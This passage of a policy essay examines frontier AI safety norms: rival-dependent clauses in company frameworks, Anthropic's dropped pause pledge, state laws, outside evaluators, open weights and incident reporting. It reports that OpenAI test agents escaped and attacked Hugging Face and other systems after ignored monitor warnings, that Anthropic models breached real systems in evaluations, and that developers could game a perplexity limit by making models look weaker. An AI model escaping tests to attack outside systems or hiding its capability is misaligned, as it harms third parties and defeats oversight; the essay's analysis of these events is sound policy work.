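Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this judgement reliably. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and what safeguards it has, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret. Risk can also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot may harm people the first never reached. And two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either alone.

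The clauses could erode standards suddenly, if one company's lapse allowed all the others to follow, or gradually, through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the total risk to 5 percent above its previous level. Every developer could call its own contribution small, yet the total would have risen by 63 percent.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights against the most capable governments used to be a company commitment and is now a recommendation for the industry.

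Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve the highest levels of security without government help. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon, and stronger models were available by the time a long laboratory trial ended. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

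Many outsiders called this a broken commitment, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund are more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noting that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and that a footnote had already let it relax them if rivals did not match them. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Anthropic now promises regular public reports on the risks of its models, but outsiders will review only some of them.

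The change was still a serious loss for the norm, because a pause by a leading company would have been a costly and highly visible warning. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race. In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, Anthropic had offered to pause first but will now mostly wait for everyone else, and if every company does the same, none will pause.

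### Did one retreat lead to another?

The order of events is the best available evidence on whether companies copied one another.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Broadens an emergency clause so that it may relax safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Makes its protocols partly dependent on whether others adopt similar ones |
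| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Publish first frameworks that compare risk with what other models or tools already allow |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds its own clause about rivals |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removes the February sentence but keeps a narrower comparison about security |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause alone |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds earlier warning levels and raises a security standard |
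| August 2026 | OpenAI | Starts rewriting its framework and pauses some training |

The clauses spread among the main American developers within seven months. The companies may have imitated each other, but they also shared a deadline and faced the same pressures. The Seoul promise had set February 2025 as the deadline for frameworks, so several companies would have published that month anyway. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following, and notes that the American government revoked its own safety requirements in January 2025.

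The evidence that Anthropic's decision in 2026 set off a cascade is weaker still. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use it as an excuse, but less than two months later Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework page with capability levels meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges this an improvement overall, though with little outside accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose reviewers who mostly share its concerns, but the changes are visible in the companies' own documents. Competition probably explains more of the weakening than imitation.

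*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a more pessimistic explanation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalisation of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in its boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Managers eventually expected engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies face the same danger, because they treat past releases without disaster as evidence of safety, largely check themselves, and are under pressure to release models.

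They predict that safety policies will become more permissive and clauses about competitors more entrenched. If companies are learning instead, changes should follow new safety information rather than competitors' moves. Barkett and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this against the record of policy revisions. The table has some evidence for each explanation. Anthropic cited competition in February 2026, while OpenAI acted in August after an accident and new evidence about a model. A few revisions can't settle the question, but researchers could find out by coding all of them.

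### State laws and outside assessors

While companies loosened some promises, three American states made others compulsory.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
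| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois requires audits that no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws address the complaint that voluntary promises carry no penalties.

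However, they mostly leave companies to decide what is safe. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. Companies have also begun to keep separate documents for the law. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said that its older framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A court might not treat breaking those extra promises as a breach of the law.

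California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold therefore already excludes models that legislators presumably wanted to cover.

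Outside scrutiny has improved faster. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026), though it can delay publication as well as redact. The companies can presumably end these arrangements, so a law that guaranteed access would be stronger.

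### Restraint on cryptography and proposed limits on capability

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*. Their models had helped find weaknesses in the methods that protect data. The companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause such research, but the statement announced no pause.

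When rivals publicly accept the same restraint, they provide some evidence of a norm. The restraint also extends an existing norm, since security researchers normally warn the people who can fix a flaw before they publish it. But government pressure may explain why the rivals accepted it, and outsiders can't check who has seen the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

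Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed a much broader restraint on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

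perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct word at position i. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate, but he objected to the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks. A company could keep its perplexity above the limit and still make its model much better at hacking.

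Kaplan's objection is strong because a limit gives developers a reason to make their models look worse. For example, training a model to chat can make it worse at predicting ordinary text without making it less capable. A set of tests for specific dangers would be harder to evade, though more complicated. The proposal is still important because it would bind several companies at once, which addresses the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

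### The Hugging Face incident

The AI agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 attacked the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so the accident showed that testing can also be dangerous.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Barkett and colleagues would expect a decision like this, although one decision doesn't prove that staff had grown used to such warnings. Outsiders can't easily find out whether they had. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the June decision.

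OpenAI responded with costly changes. It paused one type of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold and began rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

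OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's changes to both the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to cross its "Critical" threshold. Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards, but the company still released the model to the public.

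The incident has probably changed the debate, but not yet the norm. It gave governments a shared example for discussing incident reporting at the Security Council and between Washington and Beijing. The outside assessors arrived within four months. But California and New York had written their laws before the incident, and Illinois signed its law the month it happened, too soon for the bill to be a response. The companies that promised the most afterwards already had safety frameworks. A new commitment from xAI or DeepSeek would be better evidence that the norm is spreading.

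### The dispute over open weights

Mistral and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argue that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Mistral also told Axios that its customers can add the controls their own work requires (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, and no foreign government can switch it off.

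These benefits are large for most models, so a norm against all open weights would be a mistake. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for now, but recommended monitoring the risks. The case for withholding weights applies to the rare model that could help cause a catastrophe. It is stronger because users can often remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training.

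A developer can test for this by trying to make its own model dangerous before publishing it. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with its open model gpt-oss. It trained versions to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that they still fell short of its "High" danger level. Such a test is a better basis for a norm than the model's ordinary behaviour because it measures what a determined user could do with the weights.

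Chinese developers are essential to any norm against dangerous release, since they publish the best open models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed them in mid-2026, although Z.ai had promised one in Seoul. The institute's reviewers thought the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety work. There are some signs of common ground. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab has published a framework. But the commitments don't require anyone to withhold model weights.

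The clauses about rivals make this problem worse, because once one company publishes a dangerous model, others can say that withholding theirs no longer helps. Williams and colleagues note that even the EU's code seems to let companies compare their security with that of open models. A single release could therefore lower the standard for the whole industry.

### Can companies legally slow down together?

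On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the subscribers allege the company leaders' public support for slower development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

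Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement under American law, so the suit may fail, but it could still make company lawyers cautious. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose are legally riskier than sharing incident reports, because an agreement to release fewer or weaker products looks much more like an illegal cartel. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The safest course is to ask legislators for a common rule, since American law generally protects companies that lobby together.

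### Which release norms could work

The table applies the steps of norm-building in order to three possible rules.

| Step | Test before release | Report serious incidents | Withhold weights above a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing norm | Weak, mainly among leading Western developers | Emerging, and already law in some places | No shared norm across countries |
| Clear violation | No published results on release day | A known incident that passes the deadline unreported | Publishing a model that fails an agreed test |
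| Promoters | Some labs, evaluators and legislators | The same, plus many governments and Hugging Face | A few labs and campaigners |
| Critical actors | Developers that now skip or delay reports | The largest developers and their governments | Every developer near the threshold |
| Best forum | State and EU law | State and EU law, then US-China talks | US-China talks |
| Detection | Easy if results are missing, hard if tests are poor | Hard without insiders, victims or logs | Immediate, but too late |
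| Likely defection | Claiming that a model is "experimental" | Defining incidents narrowly | One developer publishing anyway |
| Prospects | Good for testing, fair for stopping after a bad result | Good | Poor in general, fair for biological weapons |

**Testing before release.** A duty to test models and publish the results will probably become normal for large companies, because the law increasingly requires publication and the leading developers already do most of this. The duty should also cover internal use and the safety of the tests, since the Hugging Face attack happened before release. It is harder to decide what must happen after a bad result. According to Xinhua, Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. But companies still judge that evidence themselves, and the main pledges to stop have become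 weaker. Legislators could require an outside assessor's agreement before a company releases a model that has crossed the company's own highest risk threshold.

A rule requiring companies to report AI incidents has the best prospects because companies would give up the least under it and nobody would have to agree on how dangerous AI is. It is also urgently needed, since governments can be victims themselves. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. New York's 72-hour limit would be a reasonable starting point for an international deadline, with fuller findings to follow.

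The main danger is that companies will define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying aviation, where crews can report near misses anonymously and without blame, and an independent board investigates accidents. An AI version could keep penalties for hiding serious harm but protect people who report near misses. It would still miss many incidents involving open-weight models.

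Violations of a norm against publishing dangerous model weights would be easy to detect, because the release and the company behind it are both public. But detection can't deter much, since punishment can't recall the copies after even one violation. The norm would therefore need support from nearly every developer able to break it, unlike the landmine ban, which helped people even while great powers stayed outside it.

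Biological weapons are the best place to start, because almost every government already forbids them. The United States and China could agree on a test and legally bar developers from publishing a model's weights unless a deliberately modified version of the model passes it. Anthropic has had difficulty interpreting biological tests, which shows that results will sometimes be unclear, so the rule should require developers to wait when they are. Chinese companies would give up little today if their models would still pass the test. The agreement will become harder to reach once one of them has a model that fails and customers waiting for it.
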